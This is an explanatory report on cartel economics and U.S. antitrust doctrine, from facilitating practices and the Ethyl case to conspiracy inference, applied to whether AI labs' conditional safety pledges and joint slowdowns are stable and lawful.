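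In an early series of experiments, published in 1963, Fouraker and Siegel tested how sellers use information about each other. Pairs of sellers chose how much to produce. When each knew only its own profits, none of the pairs came closest to the output that would maximize their joint profit. When each could also see how the other's profits depended on its choices, 31% did. Wellford reports that information had a weaker effect when sellers chose prices instead, and that with three price-setting sellers, the outcome was competitive with or without it.

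In *The Effects of Market Practices in Oligopolistic Markets* (1981, journal version 1984), Grether and Plott built laboratory markets to resemble the American industry for lead-based gasoline additives, then the subject of an FTC case. They wanted to know whether advance notice and most-favored-customer contracts affected competition, or whether the small number of sellers alone explained the outcomes. Some markets had these practices and others had the same structure without them. In the markets with the practices, sellers could trade only at announced prices, which every buyer could see at all times.

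According to Holt and Scheffman, prices in the markets without the practices stayed close to the competitive level. With the practices, they rose to about halfway between the competitive price and the Cournot price, which in the example above would mean about $8, against a cost of $6. So having few sellers was not enough by itself to raise prices. But sellers rarely managed to use advance notice to raise prices to the Cournot level. Grether and Plott ran too few experiments to show how much each practice contributed. The FTC paid for some of the early work, and Plott was a consultant to the agency on the case, but this does not explain away the difference between the two sets of markets.

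A more serious limitation is that sellers in the experiments could trade only at announced prices. This made secret discounts impossible, while two of the four producers in the real industry discounted a large share of their sales. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what the practices can do when everyone follows them than of how they affected gasoline additive prices.

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Buyers could use the figures to check whether they were paying too much, but producers could also use them to check whether a competitor was giving discounts. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication.

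Albæk and colleagues concluded that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They also published supporting data on the area around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where construction employment at first did a little better than in the country as a whole, though that advantage had more or less disappeared by the third quarter of 1994. They preferred the explanation that publication let the producers compete less intensely, which in Stigler's terms means that the authority had solved the producers' detection problem.

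The argument works by elimination and covers one product in one small country. Concrete is also close to ideal for collusion, because it is a standard product and hardens if trucked too far, so each area has only a few possible suppliers. Publishing the same information might do much less harm, or some good, in a market with many sellers. Still, customers ended up paying a fifth more without any proof that the producers had agreed on anything.

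### Innocent explanations

Each of these practices has an ordinary commercial use. A refund clause protects a buyer against paying more than a competitor. A matching promise lets a customer buy before it has finished searching for the best price. Advance notice helps customers budget. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) notes that economists often disagree about market transparency in general, which can help firms plan and buyers choose well but can also support collusion.

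Salop took the benefits seriously but thought people could exaggerate them. A seller is an odd choice to insure buyers against a fall in its own price, because it has to pay out just when it is earning less on each sale. An outside insurer could spread the risk better. The seller knows more about its future prices, but partly because it controls them, and its promise of refunds gives it a reason not to cut them. Salop viewed product standards more favorably. They remove competition over the features they fix, but he thought the efficiency gains would generally outweigh any harm. He concluded that antitrust authorities had to decide case by case.

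The question was still open thirty years later. Salop's (2012) *Developing Administrable MFN Enforcement Policy*, slides for a workshop held by the two federal antitrust agencies, listed coordination among the possible harms of most-favored-nation clauses. It listed protection against opportunism among the possible benefits, meaning protection against one party exploiting another that has already committed itself.

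### The Ethyl case

The FTC tried to turn this economics into law in a case about the gasoline additives market that Grether and Plott had imitated. Refiners added lead compounds to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, and only four companies made them in the United States. In 1974 Du Pont had 38% of the market, Ethyl 34%, PPG 16% and Nalco 12%. Demand was collapsing because new cars needed unleaded gasoline and federal rules limited lead, so new competitors were unlikely to enter. Refiners needed the product and hardly noticed its cost, so a price cut would not increase total sales.

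In its 1979 complaint, the FTC challenged several practices: selling only at a delivered price that included transportation, most-favored-nation clauses, contracts that promised at least 30 days' notice of price changes, and announcing price increases to the press. It did not allege that the companies had agreed on any of them. It argued that the practices reduced each company's uncertainty about its competitors' prices and so helped all four keep prices high. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the FTC relied on Section 5.

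In 1983 the FTC ruled against Ethyl and Du Pont by three votes to one. It rejected their main argument, that conduct which is neither predatory nor monopolistic breaks Section 5 only if there is an agreement. Under the test it adopted, a company's own practices could be unlawful if the industry was structurally prone to coordination, there was substantial evidence that competition had suffered, and no benefit to competition outweighed the harm. The FTC had some evidence of harm, since prices were highly uniform and rose although the producers had spare capacity, and Ethyl's and Du Pont's returns in the later 1970s were consistently more than one and a half times the chemical industry's average.

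Ethyl and Du Pont appealed, and in 1984 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the order in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC*. The court worried that a test based only on harm to competition would leave companies unable to tell what they could lawfully do, since each would have to predict its rivals' reactions to its own contracts. It held that, without at least a tacit agreement, the FTC must show "some indicia of oppressiveness", such as evidence that a company meant to harm competition or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason for what it did.

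The FTC could show neither. Ethyl had introduced all of the practices before 1948, when it was the only producer and had no rivals to coordinate with. It began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers asked for them. Its most-favored-nation clause assured small refiners that large refiners such as Standard Oil would not get a better price. The FTC conceded that each practice had a legitimate business purpose.

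The court also found too little evidence that the practices had caused harm. Nalco had sold more than 80% of its product at a discount, and PPG more than a third. Ethyl and Du Pont had responded with free equipment and services that a competitor would struggle to value. Between 1960 and 1974, when the same practices were already in use, the price of one of the two main compounds rose 17% and the price of the other fell 10%, while prices in general rose 57%. The judges also could not see why 30 days' notice was lawful but a few days more was not.

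The history of the practices is good evidence about Ethyl's motives but much weaker evidence about the practices' effects. A clause that a monopolist wrote for its customers' benefit can still soften competition once rivals arrive and copy it, as Salop's analysis implies. The price record is more damaging to the FTC's case, because the same practices had coexisted with falling real prices for more than a decade. An economist could reply that demand was growing then and that PPG and Nalco were trying to establish themselves in the market. That would mean the practices help firms coordinate only under certain conditions, roughly as the theory predicts, but a company would then have to judge those conditions before it knew whether its contracts were legal.

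One judge agreed that the evidence fell short but would not have decided how far Section 5 reaches. He thought the law might cover practices that are harmless in some industries and harmful in others. He said it was well suited to such uncertain cases because the FTC could only order a company to change its future conduct.

The FTC has not abandoned the theory, as its 2022 policy statement shows. Another appeals court could take a broader view of Section 5 than the Second Circuit did. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a company with customers across the country could choose the Second Circuit.

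## How a conditional safety pledge changes rivals' incentives

The condition for a stable cartel applies to a pause among AI developers too. Only the payoffs differ.

### Two labs deciding whether to slow down

Suppose two labs choose every period between racing and slowing down. If both race, each earns 6 per period. If both slow down, each earns 10, because they spend less on training and have longer to recoup the cost of each model. If only one races, it takes most of the customers and earns 15, while the other earns 2.

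If the labs faced this choice only once, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. Racing earns a lab 15 instead of 10 if the other doesn't race, and 6 instead of 2 if the other does. Both would therefore race and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by not racing. Axios saw the labs' position as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

If labs face this choice repeatedly, each can respond to a rival's racing by racing from then on. Restraint is then at least as good for a lab as racing if δ^k is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or 5/9, where, as before, δ is the discount factor and k is the rival's response time.

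| Time before the rival responds | Smallest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| Half a period | 0.31 |
| One period | 0.56 |
| Two periods | 0.75 |
| Four periods | 0.86 |

If a period is three months, no ordinary interest rate would push δ as low as 0.75, but expecting the race to end soon could. A lab that sees a one-in-three chance each quarter of somebody pulling decisively ahead has a δ of about 0.65. It would keep to the slowdown if its rival could respond within one quarter, but break it if the response took two. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly warned that very fast progress could make the race more like a single encounter, giving labs less reason to cooperate.

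Verification lowers k. A seller can hear about a rival's discount from customers, but customers can't see a secret training run, so without inspectors a lab might learn of one only when the new model comes out. Automatic reversion also helps, because if the pause ends for everyone as soon as one lab breaks it, that lab can't hope the others will hold back for the sake of safety. Anthropic's June pledge has both features, because it applies only while others verifiably slow down. Published prices and price-matching clauses play the same roles in a cartel.

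The payoff of 2 for slowing alone affects whether a lab will risk going first, even though it does not appear in the condition. Suppose a lab is unsure whether its rival will reciprocate or race regardless, and would find out after one period. With δ at 0.9, slowing is better if the chance of reciprocation is above about 11%. With δ at 0.6, that chance has to be at least 80%. A lab avoids this risk if it slows only after confirming that the others have, just as a seller that promises to match prices can safely raise its own price first. However, no lab will slow if they all wait for confirmation.

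Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, list five factors that favor cooperation on safety, all of which would also help a cartel. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the example: a large shared gain from cooperating (the 10), little to lose by slowing alone (the 2), little to gain by racing alone (the 15) and a large shared loss if everyone races (the 6).

### When the labs fear the disaster too

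The example so far counts only commercial profit. Suppose that each lab also faces an expected loss of 6 from a possible disaster if either lab races. A lone racer now earns 9, which is less than the 10 from slowing together, so a lab that expects its rival to slow will want to slow too, even if it could cheat without being caught. By contrast, each member of a price cartel would cheat if it were sure of not being caught.

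A lab that expects its rival to race will still race, since racing earns it 0 and slowing alone would earn it −4. The labs therefore need assurance about each other more than deterrence. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seemed to describe such a situation in January 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that when he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so."

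Economists and philosophers disagree about how often fear of disaster is enough to stop rivals from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that face a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the harm from a catastrophe is large enough relative to the value of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. When the harm is somewhat smaller, they pause only if they trust each other. When they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

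*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more pessimistically, that if the advantage of being first is large enough, players keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The two-lab example shows one way this can happen. Once the rival is racing, a lab faces the expected loss of 6 whether or not it races too, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. The same would be true if the loss were 600. The models therefore differ mainly on how much a lab's own restraint reduces the danger and how much the lab loses by coming second.

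In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If either firm's model gets above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. In the equilibria the paper mainly studies, both firms can pace indefinitely only if the effective hazard, a measure of the disaster risk from racing, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and both can race only if it is at most (1 − g)α.

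In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between those limits, either racing or pacing sustains itself. The firms could race even though both would earn more by pacing, and a credible pledge could move them from racing to pacing. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

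*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) compares one lab's restraint with a rule that binds every lab. In its scenario, three labs are developing AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three cut capability research to the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

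If only one lab makes that cut, the other two reduce their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the actual danger. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

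Gan also tests a rule that requires every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, but does not limit speed. The racing labs put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. He therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026.

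Gan is pessimistic about voluntary pledges on speed because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in his model choose a research share once and cannot change it, so none can punish another for breaking a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe and respond to each other, so a promise can hold. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the threat to race after any departure sustains pacing whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing, provided the hazard is not so high that the threat is no longer credible.

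A pause may also become less stable as it goes on. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries stop advancing their models but keep accumulating chips, so a secret advance could succeed faster each month. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, but less than six after two years. In his main example, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. In the two-lab example, this is like a steady rise in the payoff to racing alone. If that payoff rose from 15 to 20, the smallest δ for a one-period response would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Cartels have a similar problem with idle factories, which let a cheater expand quickly.

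### What the labs can see of each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms can hide new models until they deploy them. If one firm secretly works at full speed for six months when it should be moving at half speed, it has a lead worth three months of full-speed work by the time its rival finds out. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep to the slower pace only if secret racing would be discovered soon enough. The paper suggests that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could speed up discovery.

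Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, and each suspects that the other may never stop. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay somewhat can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each would rather wait to see the other stop first. Shortening it further restores that equilibrium.

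*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives another reason for caution. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

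With two teams, maximum enmity and skill that can reach 1.5, their formulas give these risks:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster is 25%.
- If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 50%.
- If every team knows everyone's skill, it is about 52%.

When teams know nothing, each chooses the same moderately high level of safety. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, but ignorance is never more dangerous than either. Adding teams usually increases the risk. In this example, it rises from 25% to 70% with five teams that know nothing.

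This result does not show that verifying a pause would be dangerous, because teams in the model choose their safety level once, have no agreement to enforce and cannot respond to what they learn. It does suggest that labs should learn whether a rival is keeping its promise without learning exactly how good its models are. For example, an evaluator could report that a lab is staying within a limit on training but keep its test scores confidential. This would also give the labs less commercially useful information about one another.

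### The escape clause as a matching promise

OpenAI's escape clause, which lets it lower some safeguards after a rival's lapse, can work like a promise to match a competitor's price. Suppose that keeping and dropping safeguards have the same payoffs as slowing and racing. A rival that dropped its safeguards would earn 15 until OpenAI responded. If OpenAI matched it immediately, the rival would earn only 6, less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping its safeguards. It would then do better to keep them, however impatient it was.

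The clause deters rivals in this way only if OpenAI's response is quick, certain and complete. But the clause permits a response but doesn't require one, and OpenAI must first confirm the rival's lapse. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, so some customers may still prefer the rival's less restricted product. These conditions are sensible for safety, but they weaken the deterrent.

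For the clause to deter a rival, the labs must also earn less when nobody has safeguards than when everybody does. A price war nearly always meets this condition, because the sellers lose revenue. Dropping safeguards may not, because safeguards cost money and sometimes annoy legitimate users, while the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought the product. Suppose each lab earns 10 if both have safeguards and 11 if neither does. The rival then gains by dropping its safeguards even if OpenAI matches it immediately, so the clause doesn't deter it and both labs end up without safeguards.

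Which case applies depends largely on whether AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Drug makers also profit from being first but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures. If AI developers faced similar costs, dropping safeguards together would be unprofitable, and a matching promise could protect those safeguards. The lower those costs are, the more likely the promise is to spread one developer's safety lapses to the others.

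Armstrong and colleagues describe how this could continue, with each team reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others until none wants to go further, possibly at a very dangerous level. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, so it can follow such a decline but not lead it. But if every developer except one had the same clause, they could all fall to just above the standard of the least careful developer. A lab that misjudges a rival's safeguards could also lower its own by mistake, as a seller might start a price war after a chance drop in sales.

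If OpenAI strictly applies its own condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, its lapse after a rival's should add little danger. But OpenAI's lapse could matter more if its product is popular and the rival's is obscure. On balance, the clause looks more like permission to follow a rival than a deterrent.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead gives rivals little reason to slow down. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that is not too far above the safety threshold may wait for its rival to catch up, after which both move at the safe speed. Under Anthropic's policy, the obligation to wait ends once the rival catches up, so a rival that wants Anthropic to keep waiting would have to stay behind.

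### When joint decisions reduce research

Customers would get better models later under a joint slowdown, which is why economists usually worry when rivals decide together how much research to do. But joint decisions can also increase research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two firms that first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's own costs and also lowers its rival's costs by a fraction β of that amount, which is the spillover. (This β has nothing to do with Fudenberg and Koh's.)

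If the firms choose their research jointly but still compete over sales, they do more research and produce more than rivals deciding separately when the spillover β is above one half, and less of both when it is below. For one set of demand and cost values, joint decisions raise each firm's research from 1.75 to 3.13 at a spillover of 0.8 and lower it from 2.63 to 1.59 at a spillover of 0.2.

A firm deciding alone how much research to do ignores the effect on its rival. If most of its findings leak, the rival benefits, so the firm does too little research from their joint point of view. If few leak, research mainly takes sales from the rival, so the two firms together would prefer less of it. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking for small spillovers. When spillovers are 0.4 or below, competition in both research and sales leads to more research than either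 form of cooperation they considered. They also suggested that general, early-stage research leaks more than specific development work.

For AI, this favors joint work on safety methods that labs publish and can easily copy. A lab bears the whole cost of developing such a method, and its competitors get much of the benefit. Capability research is more often secret, so if labs decided jointly how much of it to do, they would probably do less. Antitrust law ordinarily counts that reduction as a harm, but it is the purpose of a slowdown. The model cannot settle whether the reduction is good, because it treats research as lowering costs and leaves out the possibility of a disaster.

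### Profits, customers and everyone else

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the ways collaboration between rivals can hurt customers: higher prices, less output, lower quality and less innovation. The condition for a stable pact includes none of these harms, and it counts the harm from a disaster only to the extent that the labs themselves would suffer.

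A joint slowdown raises total welfare if the labs' extra profit plus the fall in expected harm to others exceeds the customers' loss. Suppose that slowing raises the two labs' combined profit from 12 to 20 per period, that customers lose 30 because better models arrive later, and that a disaster would cost everyone else 10,000.

| | Price cartel | Slowdown that cuts disaster risk by 0.1 percentage points | Slowdown that cuts it by 1 percentage point |
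|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit for the two companies | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Loss to customers | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Fall in expected harm to others | 0 | +10 | +100 |
| Change in total welfare | −22 | −12 | +78 |

The companies' profits are the same in all three cases. The slowdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.22 percentage points per period, and the companies' accounts would not show whether it does. Askell and colleagues make the same distinction without numbers. Companies in a price war would all prefer to stop, but customers benefit from it, whereas a race to cut safety can leave both companies and the public worse off.

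Customers may lose less than it seems because, as Gan points out, labs doing less capability research could use more of their chips to serve them. His model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would benefit overall. People who are not customers also lose if slower AI delays a new medicine. If companies outside the pact carry on, customers can switch to them, but the risk also falls by less.

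A delay also reduces risk only if the labs do safety research during it. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model, which grows each month the model exists, from the danger of building a stronger one. Safety research during the delay reduces both. Without it, slower development in his model means more months of exposure, and even a rule the labs chose jointly would not slow them down. A pause in which labs cut their safety teams to save money could therefore harm customers greatly without making anyone safer.

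Even Gan's common rule maximizes only the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and most of the people a catastrophe would harm. Labs that choose their own pace could therefore go too slowly for the public if they mainly wanted to save on training, or too fast if most of the danger fell on others.

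## When parallel promises become an agreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two labs can keep to a slow pace without signing anything, because each watches the other and would speed up if the other did. A formal pact could produce the same pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only the pact, so a court has to decide whether the labs made one, usually without a witness to any deal.

### Evidence of an agreement

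An agreement, which courts also call a conspiracy, is a meeting of minds between separate firms. They need not write it down or say it aloud. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the three largest American cigarette makers and said a jury could infer a conspiracy from "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding". According to Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes, the government had no testimony or document recording a deal.

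Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road. One raises its price in the morning, and the other sees the sign and does the same. This is conscious parallelism, in which rivals act alike because each watches the other, without any agreement. If the first owner had phoned to ask whether the other would follow, and the other had said yes, they would have had an agreement, even though the posted prices would be the same.

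A recording of competitors agreeing over the phone would be direct evidence of an agreement. A plaintiff who can show only parallel conduct must add plus factors, which are evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas listed the plus factors courts have considered. Most have an obvious counterpart among frontier developers.

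| Plus factor | What a plaintiff might cite after a joint slowdown |
|---|---|
| A common motive to conspire | Developers' statements that racing is dangerous, and the money they save by training less |
| Conduct that would hurt a firm acting alone but pays if all do it | Developers' statements that no lab can afford to slow by itself |
| Opportunities to conspire | Meetings of the Frontier Model Forum, or talks convened to discuss a pause |
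| A market suited to collusion | A handful of companies at the frontier |
| Pretextual explanations | Internal emails about costs, if the public reason was safety |
| Sharing of sensitive information | Exchanges about training schedules or unreleased models |
| Signaling among competitors | Essays and interviews that tell rivals what a lab would do if they slowed |

Some evidence of an agreement proves little, since a few large sellers always have a motive to compete less and usually belong to the same trade association. Conduct that would hurt a firm acting alone is usually better evidence, because it is hard to explain unless the firm expected its rivals to do the same.

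### Accepting a plan without discussing it

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). In July 1934 the manager of two affiliated cinema chains, which dominated many Texas cities, sent the same letter to eight film distributors. He named all eight as addressees, so each knew that the others had received it. He demanded that films shown in his best theaters never play later in cheaper theaters for less than 25 cents or as part of a double feature. Most of those theaters charged 15 cents or less. The distributors agreed to the demands in four of the six cities where one of the chains operated.

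The Supreme Court found, by five votes to three, that the distributors had conspired, although there was no evidence that they had discussed the letter with each other. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have lost business and goodwill, while all of them stood to profit if nearly all did it. The majority wrote that it "taxes credulity" to believe they would have made such a change without some understanding that everyone was to join. The distributors also called only local managers to testify, not the executives who would have known about any agreement, and the Court treated that omission as evidence against them. It held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, knowing that the plan calls for joint action.

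Fifteen years later the same eight distributors won *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) in the U.S. Supreme Court. All of them had refused to supply new films to the Crest, a large modern cinema in a Baltimore suburb. Its owner argued that knowingly acting alike was itself an agreement. The Court disagreed and upheld a jury verdict for the distributors. According to Applied Antitrust, each distributor had a reason to refuse that did not depend on what the others did, because the Crest competed with the downtown theaters for customers but could draw on only about a tenth as many people.

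In *Interstate Circuit*, a film distributor acting alone would have hurt itself, whereas in *Theatre Enterprises*, a distributor that refused the Crest theater alone would have lost little. Developers who say that no lab can slow down alone without losing ground are therefore helping a plaintiff argue that their parallel promises reflect an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes Anthropic's concession in June that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November to delay pretraining, which helps the defense by showing that a lab may choose a short delay without waiting for its rivals.

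### Why following a rival is lawful

The Supreme Court discussed tacit coordination in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), where it rejected a claim by Liggett, a small cigarette maker, that a larger rival had sold generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Court described how a few firms may come to share monopoly profits by recognizing their interdependence in "price and output decisions", and called this process "not in itself unlawful".

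*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same idea to the opening stage of a lawsuit. Customers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They noted that none had competed seriously in another's territory, and that one chief executive had said publicly that doing so might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court ordered the case dismissed because a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that each firm might well have chosen for itself is not enough. This matters because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand the defendants' internal documents, and many companies would rather settle than pay to produce them.

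The strongest decision for defendants is *In re Text Messaging* (2015), from the Seventh Circuit. Four carriers with about 90% of the American market had all raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents. The plaintiffs got past the motion to dismiss and obtained the carriers' documents, including an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his own company's increase "colusive". They also found evidence that he had asked for emails to be deleted. The court still ruled for the carriers without a trial. It took the executive to be complaining that T-Mobile was following its rivals' prices, which is lawful without an agreement.

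Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, had argued as a scholar in 1969 that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion. As a judge, he saw no workable way for a company to obey such a rule. A seller that knows its rivals will match its price cannot ignore this when it sets its own, and a court could hardly tell it what to charge instead. The objection would be even stronger for a pause in training, because a court would in effect be telling a company to train a model its own staff thought unsafe.

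The Ninth Circuit declined to infer an agreement from parallel conduct in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015). Guitar buyers alleged that the largest retailer, Guitar Center, had pressed several manufacturers into setting minimum advertised prices, and that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to do so. The court affirmed the dismissal because each manufacturer had its own reason to please its biggest customer, and they had adopted the policies over several years. But it accepted that extreme action against self-interest can suggest an agreement if acting alone would be so risky that no reasonable firm would do it. Price increases seldom qualify, since a seller can quickly reverse an increase that nobody follows. A long pause in frontier AI development might qualify, because a lab that paused alone could permanently lose its lead.

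### Announcements that rivals hear

In 1974 a Maryland real estate broker invited his leading competitors to dinner at a country club and told them that his firm was raising its commission from 6% to 7%. According to testimony, he said he did not care what the others did. Witnesses disagreed about what the guests said in the discussion that followed, but over the next months their firms also moved to 7%. In *United States v. Foley* (4th Cir. 1979), the appeals court upheld the criminal convictions because a jury could conclude that the broker had proposed a common increase and the others had accepted it, even if he said he did not care what they did.

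Public statements are harder to condemn than statements made only to rivals, because customers, investors and regulators have legitimate uses for them. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless refused to protect them automatically in *Petroleum Products* (1990). Oil companies had publicly announced changes in the prices and discounts they gave their dealers. The dealers would have learned of the changes from their suppliers anyway, and there was evidence that the companies hoped competitors would hear the news and follow. The court let the case go to trial because a jury could conclude that the announcements served mainly to coordinate prices.

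A shale oil case applies this reasoning to output. On August 31, 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia in New Mexico allowed most of a class action against eight American producers to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to limit drilling to raise prices. According to MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026), Garcia relied on parallel reductions in relative output combined with market structure, communications and common ownership. He considered public statements, but he also thought that some contacts between the companies went beyond the ordinary exchange of industry information.

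One defendant is Scott Sheffield, the former chief executive of Pioneer Natural Resources. In 2024 the FTC barred him from Exxon's board, alleging that he had tried to coordinate production partly through public statements (BOE Report, 2024). The agency set that order aside in 2025 under new leadership, but the private plaintiffs continued their case.

### Offers that nobody accepted

An invitation to collude cannot violate Section 1 if the rival turns it down. The government has found other ways to reach it.

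In February 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned Howard Putnam, the president of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20%, and promised to raise his own the next morning. Putnam had recorded the call and gave the tape to the Justice Department. Since there was no agreement, the government sued for attempted monopolization under Section 2, and in 1984 the Fifth Circuit allowed the case to proceed. The two airlines together had about 76% of the relevant market in Dallas, so Putnam's acceptance would have given them monopoly power at once. The theory works only where the rivals would jointly dominate a market and someone can prove that the offer was meant to achieve that dominance.

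Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require an agreement. Valassis and its only competitor printed the coupon booklets that come with American newspapers, and had been fighting a price war. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis told stock analysts on a public conference call that the company would stop using low prices to pursue its rival's customers and would charge more. He said the price war would resume if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC treated the call as an invitation to collude, partly because it contained more detail than investors needed, and obtained an order against Valassis in 2006 without having to show that the rival had accepted.

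The FTC obtained a similar order against U-Haul in 2010. It alleged that the chief executive had instructed managers to tell Budget, a competing truck rental company, about U-Haul's higher rates. He also said on an earnings call that U-Haul would keep its prices up for a while to give Budget time to follow.

Both companies settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the FTC's view. If another company litigated, the Second Circuit's requirement in *Ethyl* of proof of oppressiveness could be an obstacle for the FTC, although a detailed offer with no legitimate purpose might well meet it. The settlements only required each company to refrain from similar conduct in future.

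### Climate pledges and coal

Texas v. BlackRock is the closest recent analogy to a safety pledge, because the plaintiffs built their case on public promises that companies made for a moral reason. Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, and two more states joined later. The three firms, which hold shares in nearly every large company, together held roughly 25% to 34% of seven of the nine publicly traded coal producers in the case. The states allege that the firms agreed to use those shares to make the producers mine less coal.

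BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had all joined Net Zero Asset Managers, whose members committed to aim for net zero emissions across all the assets they managed by 2050 or sooner. BlackRock and Vanguard joined on the same day, and State Street joined a few weeks later. BlackRock and State Street also joined a second initiative, Climate Action 100+. The firms then voted against some coal company directors or pressed the companies' managers directly. Between 2019 and 2022, the coal producers' output fell by 18–19% while average prices rose by 21–25%.

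On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the Eastern District of Texas refused to dismiss the antitrust claims. He thought joining the groups was strong circumstantial evidence of an agreement when the goals the defendants had signed up to would naturally reduce coal output. He did not accept it as direct evidence, because signing announced a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. With the plus factors, he found an agreement plausible, but he acknowledged, "This is a close call."

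One of those plus factors was that the three firms shared a moral motive to fight climate change. Kernodle added that good intentions do not excuse an antitrust violation. If developers justify a slowdown by the danger of AI, a plaintiff could likewise cite their sincerity as evidence of an agreement. That evidence would be weak, though, because a firm that believes coal is ruining the climate has a reason to sign a climate pledge whether or not its competitors do. Kernodle's better argument was that each firm's pressure on the coal companies was more likely to succeed if the others joined in.

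The other plus factors were an economic motive, since the firms owned shares in producers that profited when prices rose, and an alleged agreement to make the producers disclose their future output. The defendants pointed to their promises to keep acting independently. Kernodle treated the meaning of their commitments as a disputed fact that he did not have to resolve so early in the case. A disclaimer in a safety pledge may therefore help a developer at trial even if it doesn't get the case dismissed beforehand.

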